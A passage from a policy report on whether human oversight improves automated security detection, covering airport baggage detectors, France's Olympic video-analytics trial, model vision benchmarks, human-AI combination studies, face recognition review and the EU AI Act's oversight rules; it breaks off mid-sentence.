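Alarm-only viewing goes further, because people see only the bags that the detector flags. On 21 April 2026, Smiths Detection (2026) announced that the European Civil Aviation Conference had certified its weapons detector for cabin baggage, which clears the way for this arrangement at checkpoints. The certificate covers the detector on one model of CT scanner, which builds a three-dimensional X-ray image. The Netherlands and Germany had already given national approval. Certification means the detector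 met the first European performance standard for such products, but the announcement gives no hit rate or false alarm rate.

Permission to automate a decision does not mean that an airport has automated it. Passenger Terminal Today reported in January 2026 that Frankfurt Airport has put the technology on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals, and that checkpoint staff make the final decision about the articles it finds. How much of a safeguard this is depends on whether staff also inspect the bags without marked articles or never see them.

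Airports can estimate how good a detector must be before screeners stop viewing unmarked bags. With alarm-only viewing, the checkpoint finds a threat only if the detector marks it and the screener upholds the alert. In the four-month airport study, screeners who inspected every bag detected about 85.5% of projected threats. A detector with a 90% hit rate would match that figure only if screeners upheld 95% of its correct alerts. They might do so for guns, which are easy to recognise once marked. They upheld only about half of the correct alerts for bombs hidden in electronics, so the same detector would yield a detection rate of around 45%. Alarm-only viewing makes much more sense for explosives if the alerts lead directly to a search.

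It is hard to establish whether commercial weapons detectors reach a 90% hit rate. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) covered ten manufacturers. Those that disclosed figures reported hit rates above 80% for almost all categories, and often above 90%, with false alarm rates averaging below 5%. Each had tested its product on a different set of weapons, so buyers could not compare the figures. Products have improved since, and certification now provides a common test, but how informative a certificate is depends on which weapons the test includes.

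### Weapons the detector has not learned

Explosives detectors identify materials, so they may still detect a bomb of unfamiliar design if it contains a familiar explosive. Weapons detectors learn shapes from example images. Manufacturers told CASRA they needed hundreds or even thousands of images to train a detector on a new type of item. Some made artificial images by merging pictures of weapons into pictures of harmless bags.

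According to EU Global Threats, authorities in Europe and elsewhere report seizing more gun parts from arms traffickers, relative to complete guns, than before. The parts are small, and a smuggler can spread them over several bags. 3D-printed guns may contain carbon-filled plastic, which has a different density on an X-ray from the usual metal. Such objects rarely turn up in baggage, so images of them are scarce. The assessment recommends that testers keep updating their standards with information from arms trafficking investigators, and that the EU build a shared library of training images.

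An average hit rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a detector finds 90% of ordinary guns but only 10% of printed ones, and one gun in 20 is printed. Its overall hit rate is 86%, but an attacker who knows about the gap will bring a printed gun and have a 90% chance of getting past the detector.

People do not reliably find unfamiliar weapons either. Players of the baggage game Airport Scanner found only 27% of the rarest items. A screener's advantage is being able to reject a bag because it contains something they cannot identify. However, screeners who clear only bags in which they recognise everything also reject many more harmless bags.

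Once somebody has identified a new weapon, software has an advantage because the manufacturer can add images of it to the training data and update every machine, whereas an airport must train each screener. People are therefore most useful between a weapon's first appearance and the update. If screeners view only the bags that trigger an alarm, they don't see the bags in which an unknown weapon is likely to travel.

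### France's test of video detectors

A detector used in a public place often has to recognise an event, whose meaning may depend on what people intend, rather than an object in a bag. France tested such detectors under a 2023 law passed for the Paris Olympics. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes ran them on camera feeds at sporting and cultural events, and an operator checked the alerts. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), found that results differed greatly between the types of event the detectors had to recognise.

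| Event | Share of alerts that were correct | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden zone | RATP 79%, SNCF 74% | People on a platform who appeared to be on the track; branches; animals |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Police 21 of 21 | A reversed setting at the Cannes marathon |
| Excessive crowd density | RATP 88%, police 90% | People packed too tightly to count |
| Sudden crowd movement | Police 2 of 2 | Groups walking calmly the same way |
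| Abandoned object | RATP 22%, SNCF 33% | Benches, bins, puddles, seated people |
| Firearm | No overall count (Cannes only) | Outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs |
| Fire | Police 4 of 7 | Car lights, illuminated signs, reflections |
| Person on the ground after a fall | No overall count | People lying down deliberately; a pavement |

The RATP figures come from the Olympics, the police figures from the Paralympics, and the SNCF figures from six events. SNCF separately reported that more than 80% of its alerts during the Olympics were correct. That figure is inconsistent with the counts in the same evaluation, because it would require more correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics than SNCF recorded at all six events.

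These are positive predictive values, so they don't measure missed events. Only some of the organisations checked for misses, and only occasionally. The Comité d'évaluation would have liked staff to stage incidents, for example by leaving a bag, to see whether the software detected them. Some settings were also so strict that there was little opportunity for false alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics.

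### Intent and context on camera

The software did best where its designers had defined an event by a person's position instead of their intent. A person on a railway track is in danger whatever their reason for being there, so the software only has to detect that somebody has crossed a line. One of the offences it caught at SNCF was urinating in a closed area. A person on the ground is harder to interpret because they may have collapsed or may be resting, and their position does not show which. An operator can look at how the person got there and how bystanders are reacting.

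The trial is good evidence that this software could not distinguish a fall from a rest, but weak evidence that people reliably can, because the French organisations rarely compared their operators' detections with the software's. The camera operators who watched 90 minutes of industrial footage detected only half of the target behaviours, so operators may not read intentions well.

Another problem was that many alerts were correct but harmless in context, like benign triggers in cyber security. An alert might flag an authorised maintenance worker in a forbidden zone, for example. During the Olympics, RATP received 1,569 correct alerts and passed 14 of them, fewer than 1%, to its command post. It had so many staff in its stations that they were often already dealing with the problems. At SNCF, 102 of 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics were correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning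 equipment, which left 21 worth checking.

Staff can put some of this context into the software by drawing the forbidden zone more precisely, switching off detection at certain hours or requiring a minimum interval between alerts. At the Cannes film festival, the detectors produced 37,194 alerts. Operators processed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen better-placed cameras, raised the thresholds and worked more closely with the supplier. These changes helped operators keep up with the alerts, although many were still wrong.

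However, conditions keep changing. Extra furniture at the Gare du Nord during the Olympics, along with puddles after heavy rain, caused many false alerts about abandoned objects. The software did not learn from its mistakes during the trial, whereas a person can recognise new benches without retraining.

The software led to very few interventions that would not have happened without it. The Comité d'évaluation counted one by the Paris police and four by SNCF during the Olympics and Paralympics. The committee warned against judging the system by that number alone, because the police presence was exceptional and an operator's check can be useful even when nobody goes to the scene. The French Sénat found the results too limited to justify keeping the system or abandoning it. The Assemblée nationale has since considered running the experiment at the 2030 Winter Games.

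### Newer models that can describe a scene

The French detectors each looked for a fixed set of events. Newer models can answer questions about a picture or video, so they might distinguish a resting traveller from a casualty without a special rule. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) introduces 14,133 real surveillance videos with written descriptions for training and testing such models. The videos average about a minute, and classifying them is easier than watching a camera for weeks while almost nothing happens.

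*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audited methods for detecting unusual events in surveillance video. It concluded that their high AUC scores reflect how researchers set up the tests and do not show how reliable a deployed system would be. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen unusual clip a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It summarises performance across all alert thresholds, but a control room has to choose one. If a model assesses footage in ten-second clips and wrongly flags 1% of them, each camera produces about 86 false alerts a day. The audit recommends testing methods on a different kind of footage from that used to develop them, and reporting results at a stated threshold.

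Still images allow a more direct comparison with people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about pictures. Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. They repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, which are common in packed bags and station concourses.

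The 73% describes what kinds of errors the models made, not how often they made them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% of all the questions correctly, while individual people answered 91% of a subset correctly. The comparison is rough, and if anything the test is harsh on the models, because its questions were chosen from those that at least one model had got wrong. People did best on pictures, the models' weakest area. These results don't show that people generally see better than current models, but the best evidence that human help is useful still concerns vision.

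Consistency matters more in security than in most uses of AI because a monitoring system must answer much the same question about a camera feed all day. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did so for 92% of the question sets, and the top five averaged 86%. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with arithmetic. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

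Many systems handle clear cases automatically and pass doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the system marks its wrong answers as uncertain. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. An operator who saw only the answers with doubt or alternatives would miss most of the errors. Security detectors usually give a numerical score, which may be a better guide than wording, but a buyer would have to test it on the detector's own mistakes.

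A second model may not catch them either. In one set of four spatial questions from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. *HumanVQA* (2026) found more variety in the errors of eleven strong models. Of 518 picture questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the models. Each model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people had missed. The two results differ partly because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that are hard for models. Attackers would do the same, so an airport should not assume that two detectors fail independently.

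Two studies help explain why models have difficulty with intent and context. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that require visual intuition. In 41% of the failures, the model did not infer something that the picture did not directly show. In 20%, it misidentified an object, a person or a person's role. Security systems have to judge roles when they distinguish a maintenance worker from a trespasser. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found that models left out a growing share of objects as scenes became more crowded, which could hide a dangerous crowd from a control room. The models also tended to answer "same" when they could not tell whether two images differed, so they could miss an object that somebody had just left behind.

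### When two judgements are better than one

The screeners who did worse than their detector fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

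When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments produced both outcomes using the same interface and equally accurate AI systems. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

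Let A be the AI's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that the person leaves alone, and r the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Together they score

A × k + (1 − A) × r,

which is better than A only if

(1 − A) × r > A × (1 − k).

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who overrules one in 20 of its right answers must correct more than 45% of its wrong ones to improve on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a person who overrules one in 100 of its right answers must correct more than 99% of its wrong ones. People therefore have to become much more selective about overruling the AI as it improves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off and tests it on seven medical studies. In three, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, people did not correct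 enough of the AI's errors.

Researchers have questioned how far the 2024 result applies. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that the losses arise partly from the design of the experiments, since people need feedback and experience to learn when a machine is wrong. The problem appears to persist, although the studies published in 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). A larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), again found that human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, 171 results) but better than people alone (g = 0.53, 1,955 results).

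In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Other ways of combining human and AI judgement can do better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that compared over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written medical cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI models gave better results than either group alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

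Automatic referral follows the same principle, because neither the detector nor the screener can overrule a correct alarm from the other. Their false alarms also add up, so the rule suits decisions in which the response is minor, such as opening a bag, but would be very unsuitable for deciding whether to send armed police to a school.

### Three reasons for keeping a person

People defend human judgement in security monitoring because a person may detect more than an automated system, handle situations nobody planned for, or take responsibility for the decision. They often switch between these reasons, but each supports a different role for the person.

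| Decision | Does a person detect more? | Does a person help with the unforeseen? | Does someone need to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a known object | In unmarked cases, yes; by cancelling explosives alerts, no | Little | Mostly for the choice of threshold |
| Recognising a new threat | Possibly, until the next update | Yes | Mostly for keeping the detector up to date |
| Reading intent | Plausible, but poorly tested | Yes | Yes, if staff may stop or detain someone |
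| Weighing context | Yes, for facts that the software lacks | Yes | Yes, if the fact decides how staff treat someone |
| Choosing a response | Not a detection task | Yes, if the response is risky | Yes, increasingly with the harm a mistake could do |

One reason to keep people involved in security decisions is that they can improve detection, and experiments can test whether they do. At present, this reason supports having screeners inspect images that raised no alert and having operators check video alerts that depend on local facts, but it does not support letting screeners overrule explosives alerts. It would no longer justify inspecting unmarked bags if a future detector missed so little that screeners found nothing more in them. The same would be true of having analysts review cyber security alerts if an AI agent closed them more accurately than the analysts did.

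Unforeseen threats are a reason for people to keep checking some of the cases that the machine clears, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose screeners inspect a random 10% of unmarked bags and would recognise half of the weapons of a new type. Each such weapon then has a 5% chance of being found. A smuggler who makes 20 trips has a 64% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), after which the manufacturer can update the detector. A bomber needs only one trip, so random checks offer little protection against a new kind of bomb. To guard against one, an airport would have to keep screeners looking at every bag or use a second detector that works on a different physical principle.

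A human operator can provide accountability without being more accurate than the software. When an SNCF operator followed up an alert and saw someone in a railway tunnel without permission, the official record of the offence named the operator and left out the software, because a person had established the offence from the live pictures. The accused can then question someone about what happened. This is valuable when the consequence is a fine, an arrest or a drawn gun, and the law sometimes requires it. It is much less useful when the operator has no real basis for disagreeing with the machine. Half of the correct alerts on bombs in electronics looked harmless to trained professionals. A screener who cancelled one of these alerts would be blamed for a decision that more care could not have made reliable. It would be fairer to hold accountable whoever chose the detector, set its threshold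 and decided what happens to marked bags.

Choosing a response also requires knowing what is possible at that moment. SNCF did not use the detectors in stations where nobody could have reached the scene in time. At a rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris, police sent a drone to look before sending a patrol. Software could use staff locations and travel times to suggest a response, and it can safely order one that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as a bag search or a closer look from a second camera. The more harm a mistaken response could do, the stronger the case for leaving the decision to a person who can gather more evidence first and has the authority to send nobody.

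## Human review of face matches and the law on oversight

European Union law will require human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, with the strictest rule for systems that identify people at a distance. In principle, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule depends on people being able to tell when a face recognition system has matched the wrong person.

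### From a photograph to a possible match

A face recognition system converts each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It then calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The system can wrongly link two different people (a false match) or fail to link two pictures of the same person (a false non-match).

At an automatic passport gate, the system compares the traveller with one passport photograph. An officer who reviews the result decides whether both faces belong to the same person. In a database search, the system compares one photograph with thousands or millions of others. It returns a single alert or a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and the reviewer decides which candidate, if any, is the right person.

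Police Professional's *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT* describes three ways British police use facial recognition. In live use, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In retrospective use, officers search a database for a face from an earlier recording. In a newer method, an officer photographs someone in the street and runs the search from a mobile device.

A larger database produces more false matches. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives laboratory results for the software that Essex Police use. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the system raised a false alert for one in 5,700 people who were not on it. With 1,800 on the list, the rate was one in 57,000. Both figures imply the same error rate for a single comparison:

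1 / (5,700 × 18,000) = 1 / (57,000 × 1,800) ≈ 1 in 100 million.

The system was equally accurate in each comparison but made ten times as many. A larger database also makes the reviewer's job harder, because the most similar stranger among a million people looks more like the wanted person than the most similar stranger among a thousand.

### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

People make many mistakes matching strangers' faces, even with only one document to check. In White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

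Reviewing candidate lists is harder. Australia's passport office searches its database with every applicant's photograph to check whether the applicant already has a passport under another name. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* explains that staff must then check that none of the highest-ranked faces is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs. Each list contained eight faces from a database of more than a million, and half of the lists included an older picture of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was absent.

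| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who checked lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. The passport staff had worked there for an average of eight years, and length of service had no clear relation to accuracy. The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often, though they overlooked the applicant about as often as the other groups. Their advantage may have come from training, natural ability or both.

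These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the software predated the deep learning methods that have since made face recognition far more accurate. Better software should put the right person in the list more often, but its wrong candidates may also be more convincing.

### The mistakes of current algorithms

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on errors made by four current commercial algorithms. Each of 801 untrained reviewers judged nine false matches and three true ones from a single algorithm, without knowing what it had decided. The false matches came from three security levels. At the lowest, the threshold would wrongly accept between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people as matches, and at the highest, between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

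Reviewers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the stricter settings, because a strict threshold removes the poor lookalikes and leaves the closest ones. The share they caught also varied by algorithm, although all four algorithms were similarly accurate, so a buyer cannot judge from accuracy alone how well people can check a system's matches.

The researchers made the test deliberately hard by using the three highest-scoring false matches at each level. Their dataset would have produced about 20 false matches per algorithm at the strictest level, so reviewers would probably do better on a typical one.

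A stricter threshold can still protect innocent people. Suppose it cuts false matches from 100 to 10, while the share that reviewers catch drops from 70% to 40%. Reviewers then miss six false matches instead of 30, although they also catch only four instead of 70.

### What the algorithm's answer does to a reviewer

Reviewers at work usually know what the system has decided. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured the effect of that knowledge. Volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same" or "different", supposedly the judgement of a computer or another person, but the labels were unrelated to whether the faces actually matched.

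| | Label "same" | Label "different" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people judged to be the same | 25% | 17% | 19% |
| Same person correctly recognised | 72% | 66% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.39 |

The differences in sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance. The labels mainly made people more likely to give the answer on the label. Labels attributed to a person had as much influence as those attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. Every alert in a police control room effectively carries the label "same".

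A warning may not stop an algorithm's labels from influencing people who compare faces. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) gave participants labels from an invented algorithm. Participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them, according to Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025).

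In their own experiment, Hua and colleagues had 129 people judge 78 pairs of faces, then showed them a simulated system's answer and let them change their minds. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants knew this. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below the system's own. These figures mean that participants ended up rejecting 15–23% of the system's correct answers, depending on how often they accepted its wrong ones.

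Participants also abandoned a correct answer to agree with the system in 138 of the 774 judgements where it was wrong. The faces had disappeared from the screen by then, so participants, unlike most real reviewers, could not look again. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people weigh advice than of how well they inspect a disputed match.

A reviewer might do better with a similarity score than with only a verdict. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested both using a real system and 160 pairs of faces, one in ten of which showed two different people. Scores and verdicts improved sensitivity about equally, but people who saw only verdicts became more inclined to answer "match". Those who saw scores were more cautious when a score was close to the threshold. The system made no errors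 on these pairs, and nobody in either group did as well.

Scores can also mislead reviewers. In Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 people compared a suspect's picture with three candidates, none of whom was meant to be the suspect. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, but the scores did not affect whom they picked. In a second task, they most often picked the candidate who had been randomly assigned a history of similar crimes.

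More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants picked somebody in the first task, when the right answer was "none of them". The participants were members of the public, and a police examiner might be more careful. Even so, asking people to choose from a list seems to encourage them to pick someone.

### Reviewers in police operations

In 2019, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent study of live face recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police. They analysed 42 alerts. Staff who compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph dismissed 16 of them as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks showed that the system had misidentified 14 of the 22 people they stopped and correctly identified eight.

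Review did some good. Staff dismissed 16 alerts, and if all 16 were false, they prevented 16 mistaken stops. Nobody checked the identities of the people in those alerts, so some of the alerts may have been correct. Staff also let at least 14 false matches through, so they caught at most about half of the false matches.

False matches now appear much rarer. In the Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot in Croydon, staff monitored cameras remotely while officers on the ground looked for the people the system had matched. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests from more than 470,000 people who passed the cameras, or about one arrest per 2,700 people. London's railway police scanned over 500,000 faces with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*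 (2026). Neither result shows how much human review contributed, because that would require counting the right and wrong alerts that staff dismissed.

Reviewers of live face recognition see only the matches the system flags, so they cannot correct its misses. Biometric Update reports that when paid actors walked past the Essex system, it identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory.

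A reviewer who judges one match at a time is also unlikely to notice bias, which becomes visible only across many cases. In December 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said it had just learned of historical bias in the algorithm police used for retrospective searches (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*). In some circumstances, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in its results. The ICO has since audited five police forces and found that they complied with data protection law less well in retrospective searches than in live use. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists staff training and senior oversight among the areas that need work.

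### How Robert Williams became a suspect

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a watch theft he had not committed. The Michigan State Police had searched for the thief's face using an image from the shop's surveillance video. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the one it had ranked ninth, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026).

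Williams's face ranked ninth on the algorithm's list, so the examiner had not simply accepted the top match. The length of the list may have contributed to the mistake. The same paper describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, they found the right person less often and raised more false alarms.

Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked him out. As at Kenwood, the identification did not independently confirm the match, because the search had selected Williams for resembling the man in the same video.

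Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit. A face search had produced an old police photograph of her, a detective put it in a line-up, and the victim picked it. In both cases, several people handled the match, but none of them had evidence that could have ruled the suspect out, such as where the suspect had been at the time.

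### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use. Suppliers must design the systems for this, with measures that match the risks. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, and evidence from face recognition suggests how realistic each requirement is.

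| An overseer must be able to | Evidence from face recognition |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance | Reviewers of single matches cannot easily see a bias in error rates |
| Remain aware of automation bias | People followed labels they had instructions to ignore |
| Interpret the output correctly | Similarity scores made people more cautious about uncertain matches |
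| Disregard, override or reverse the output | People rejected many right answers and accepted many wrong ones |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | The matching experiments did not test this |

Under the two-person rule, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face in a crowd and a watchlist, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as those at a passport gate. According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

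In the study by Howard and colleagues, one reviewer shown the label "same" accepted 25% of false matches and 72% of true ones. If two reviewers made independent errors and a match required both to accept it, only 6% of false matches would pass (0.25²), but so would only 52% of true ones (0.72²). Requiring both to accept would protect innocent people but lose more correct identifications.

Two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a good lookalike can fool them both. Suppose half of the false matches fool 45% of reviewers and the other half fool 5%. One reviewer still accepts 25% on average, but two reviewers together accept about 10%, rather than the 6% expected if their errors were independent. The second reviewer should also decide before learning the first one's answer, since labels from people were as persuasive as labels from computers. Article 14's requirement that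 reviewers check matches separately may therefore be as important as its requirement that there be two of them.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats a second check as disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to arrest or detention. The Act also prohibits most live face recognition by police in public places. It does not bind police in Britain, which has left the EU.

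None of these oversight duties is in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

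### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such rules rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies and concludes from the available research that people cannot do what these policies ask of them.

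Green also argues that a faulty or controversial algorithm looks safe enough to adopt if an agency can point to a human reviewer. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer for not catching the error. Green proposes holding the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain approval through a democratic public review.

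One reply is that Green sets the standard too high. Review can be worthwhile even if it catches only half of the errors, as long as it does not create too many new ones. The London trials support this, since there would probably have been more mistaken stops without the control room check. Edakoth and colleagues also found that untrained people catch some of the errors that current algorithms make. Green's conclusion about people in general is therefore too strong for face matching.

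Another reply is that poor results depend on who reviews the matches and under what conditions. The facial examiners in the 2015 test did much better than ordinary passport staff, and Article 14 requires the people doing the two-person check to have competence and training. Specialists interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also say that oversight depends on training and authority. But even the examiners were wrong on 31% of lists, so training alone would not make candidate lists safe.

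Defenders of the Act can also point out that oversight is not its only safeguard. Oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those for accuracy and data quality. This answers the charge that having a human reviewer excuses a bad algorithm, as long as regulators enforce those other requirements.

Green's point about blame still holds despite these replies. Like a screener faced with a bomb hidden in a laptop, a reviewer who sees two similar faces may have no sound basis for overruling the machine. The replies also need evidence, since each depends on how well a particular group of reviewers performs with a particular system.

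### Proof that oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) covers tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its reviewers have attended a course, but not that they recognise false matches.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court found the force's policy compatible with human rights law and its safeguards effective. The court was judging whether the policy was lawful, so its ruling does not show how many errors the force's reviewers catch.

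An organisation could measure that by inserting cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work, much as airports do with threat image projection. White, Dunn and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into candidate lists. A police force would also need false matches. It should use ones its own algorithm had produced at its usual threshold, because random pairs of strangers would be too easy. It would have to stop these test cases from reaching officers in the street.

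Real errors are too rare for this purpose. If reviewers catch about 80% of false matches, measuring that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 false matches.

At the rate in the railway trial, a force would have to scan about 123 million faces to collect that many.

The results should include how often reviewers reject true matches and how their decisions compare with the algorithm's, with errors reported separately by demographic group. The force should also check what happened after each real rejection, since armed police still went to Kenwood after a correct one.

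## Ways to change the operator's job

An organisation can make its operators more effective without buying a better detector. It can change how long they work at a screen, what they practise on, how alerts look, what they know about the detector, and who may act on their decisions. The evidence for these measures is uneven. The main studies of session length and practice threats tested professional screeners, but the experiment on alert formats tested 18 students.

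### Session length and breaks

Breaks are a precaution against the decline in detection that can occur during a long watch. Managers can use fixed rotation, where everybody changes position after the same length of time, or set a longer maximum and let operators stop earlier if their concentration fails.

*Work design for airport security officers* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared three break schedules. Seventy-two students searched grey X-ray images for guns and knives in a one-hour session, with either two ten-minute breaks, two five-minute breaks, or pauses whenever they liked. Performance did not differ between the schedules. For screeners who work in a remote room and have no other duties, the shorter breaks would free ten minutes of each hour. But the experiment had no group that had to work without breaks, and students in a single session may not tire as screeners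 do late in a shift.

Half of the students could also choose how much help they got from a detector: none, an alert that a threat might be present, or a marker at the threat's location. These students detected threats no better than those without a detector, although they were less reluctant to report one. Managers therefore have a better reason to let operators choose when to take breaks than to let them choose how much help they get from a detector, since screeners at an airport who could end their own sessions reported higher engagement.

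That airport's results suggest that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes are safe unless the checkpoint is busy. However, CASRA's *September 2024 publication on remote versus local cabin baggage screening* (2024) summarises the study by Latscha and colleagues, in which detection declined over time both at the lane and in the remote room, and more steeply when task load was high.

A sensible rule would allow longer sessions only in quiet periods, but airports cannot copy each other's definition of "quiet". Meuter and Lacherez counted a load above about 5.4 images a minute as high. At the airport that tried longer sessions, the average load was 8.7 images a minute and a high load was about 12, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 29* (2023). Each airport would have to find the load at which its own screeners' hit rate starts to fall.

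Letting operators decide when to stop also assumes that they feel tired when their work gets worse. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on shift work, quotes a finding that fatigue and risk follow different trends as working hours vary. Operators who may stop early therefore still need a time limit. European airports have little room to experiment for now, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449*, which amended the aviation security rules in February 2026, left the 20-minute limit unchanged.

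### Practice threats

Threat image projection is a remedy for the low-prevalence effect. The one-hour simulation in Buser's thesis suggests that telling screeners to expect threats would not give the same benefit. The researchers told screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners' response tendency still took about 20 minutes to adjust, apparently because they had to encounter the threats before their expectations changed.

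When threats were common in the same experiment, screeners detected more of them but also rejected more of the harmless bags, because they had become more willing to say "threat" without becoming more skilled. Projection probably has this effect too. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the experiment compared prevalences of 12.5% and 50%, both far higher than at an airport.

Projection also gives each screener a score, and Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections make the score reasonably reliable. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, closely matched how reliability grew with the number of projections:

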